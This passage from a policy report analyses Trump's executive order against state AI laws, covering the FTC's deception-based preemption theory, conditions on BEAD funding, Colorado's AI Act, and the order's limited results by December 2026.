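Trump's instruction to the FTC depended on an unusual reading of consumer protection law. The FTC Act forbids businesses to deceive customers, and federal law prevails when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. Under this reading, a state law that made a company change a model's truthful answer into a false one would force the company to deceive its customers, so the FTC Act would override the state law.

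The reasoning is sound if a state law requires a false answer. Few laws say that, so the administration has to show that a duty to avoid discrimination amounts to a duty to mislead. ZwillGen called this a notable reversal, because earlier FTC guidance had warned companies that biased algorithms could get them into legal trouble. Jung (2026), in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, expected the commission to try anyway. A policy statement would also be weaker than a regulation, since it explains how the commission reads the law and courts can read it differently.

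According to IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?*, presidents had historically avoided ordering specific policy outcomes from the FTC. A court should give the statement less weight if the White House requested its conclusion in advance than if the commission reached it by investigating AI products.

### Conditions on federal money

The argument that only Congress can override state law is strongest against the grant conditions. Congress controls federal spending, and an agency can attach a condition to a grant only if a statute allows it. Ted Cruz's rewrite of the first moratorium would have linked BEAD money to state AI laws by statute, but the Senate deleted it. Commerce therefore has to find its authority in the 2021 law that created BEAD, which Congress wrote before this dispute began. Trump's wording reflects this difficulty, since he told Commerce to withhold the funds only "to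 the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* reported that Cody Venzke of the ACLU called the order unconstitutional, arguing that the Supreme Court had denied presidents the authority to act "unilaterally and retroactively." Retroactivity would matter for BEAD because the government had divided the program's money among the states in 2023, more than two years before the order.

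A funding threat can work even if a court would eventually reject it, because a legislature writing next year's budget may drop an AI bill rather than wait for a ruling. Bullock considered the funding section the part of the order that could most affect state legislation. Like Cruz's rewrite, the threat would put the most pressure on the states that most needed BEAD money. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quoted, had identified these as small conservative states with large rural populations, although the administration complained mainly about Democratic states.

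### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law is the only state law Trump criticized by name in the signed order. The 2024 act requires companies that use AI in important decisions, such as hiring, to guard against "algorithmic discrimination." Trump wrote that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results."

Trump's order did not itself change the duties that the act imposes on a Denver employer that screens job applicants with AI software, or the date those duties would begin. Commerce could put the act on its list and try to cut off Colorado's non-deployment BEAD funds. Another agency could offer the state a grant in return for a promise not to enforce the act. The task force could sue and ask a federal judge for an injunction to stop enforcement during the case. The state keeps its power to enforce the act until a judge grants an injunction, Congress preempts the act, or Colorado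 agrees to change or suspend it. Colorado's legislators had already given the employer more relief than an executive order could when they postponed the act's start in August 2025.

If the same employer's software rejected women more often than men, the employer might have it adjusted to comply with Colorado law. Under the FTC's theory, the administration would consider the original ranking truthful and the adjusted one deceptive. But a ranking predicts which applicants will do the job well, and if the software learned from years of biased hiring, the adjusted ranking could be more accurate. Whether the law forces anyone to deceive would then depend on the particular software, which is a poor basis for declaring the whole law preempted.

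The FTC still named Colorado's law in a policy statement it proposed on 1 July 2026. According to a summary by the podcast The Framework (2026), the proposal treats the law as impliedly preempted wherever it conflicts with the FTC Act, meaning that the commission infers the preemption although Congress never stated it. Even a final statement would not suspend Colorado's law, though a company could cite the statement when defending itself against the state.

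### What the order had produced by December 2026

The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. WLF wrote in June that the other agencies had "missed the mark." Commerce had published neither its list of onerous laws nor its notice about BEAD funds, both due on 11 March. Without the list, the FCC's deadline had not started. The funding penalty also relied on the list, but the task force could sue without it. Sacks, whom agencies were supposed to consult at almost every stage, had stepped down in late March (Kahn 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

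The FTC was sixteen weeks late and issued only a proposal. Some supporters of preemption doubted that it would work in practice or worried about its effect on free speech (Miller and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*). Schweppe had left the commission before the original deadline, and there is no evidence that he worked on the proposal.

States kept legislating. The Framework noted that on 30 June, the day before the FTC acted, New Jersey passed one law on children's safety online and another against using algorithms to set rents. Under a California law enacted the same day, only humans can hold staff jobs in public schools. In late November, EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The technology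 industry was still asking for a single rulebook while Congress weighed a federal minimum (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). On 2 December, Keith reported that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate had debated federal preemption (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

The instruction to write a proposal for Congress had a clearer result, the White House recommendations of March 2026, which Schweppe supported in his essay.
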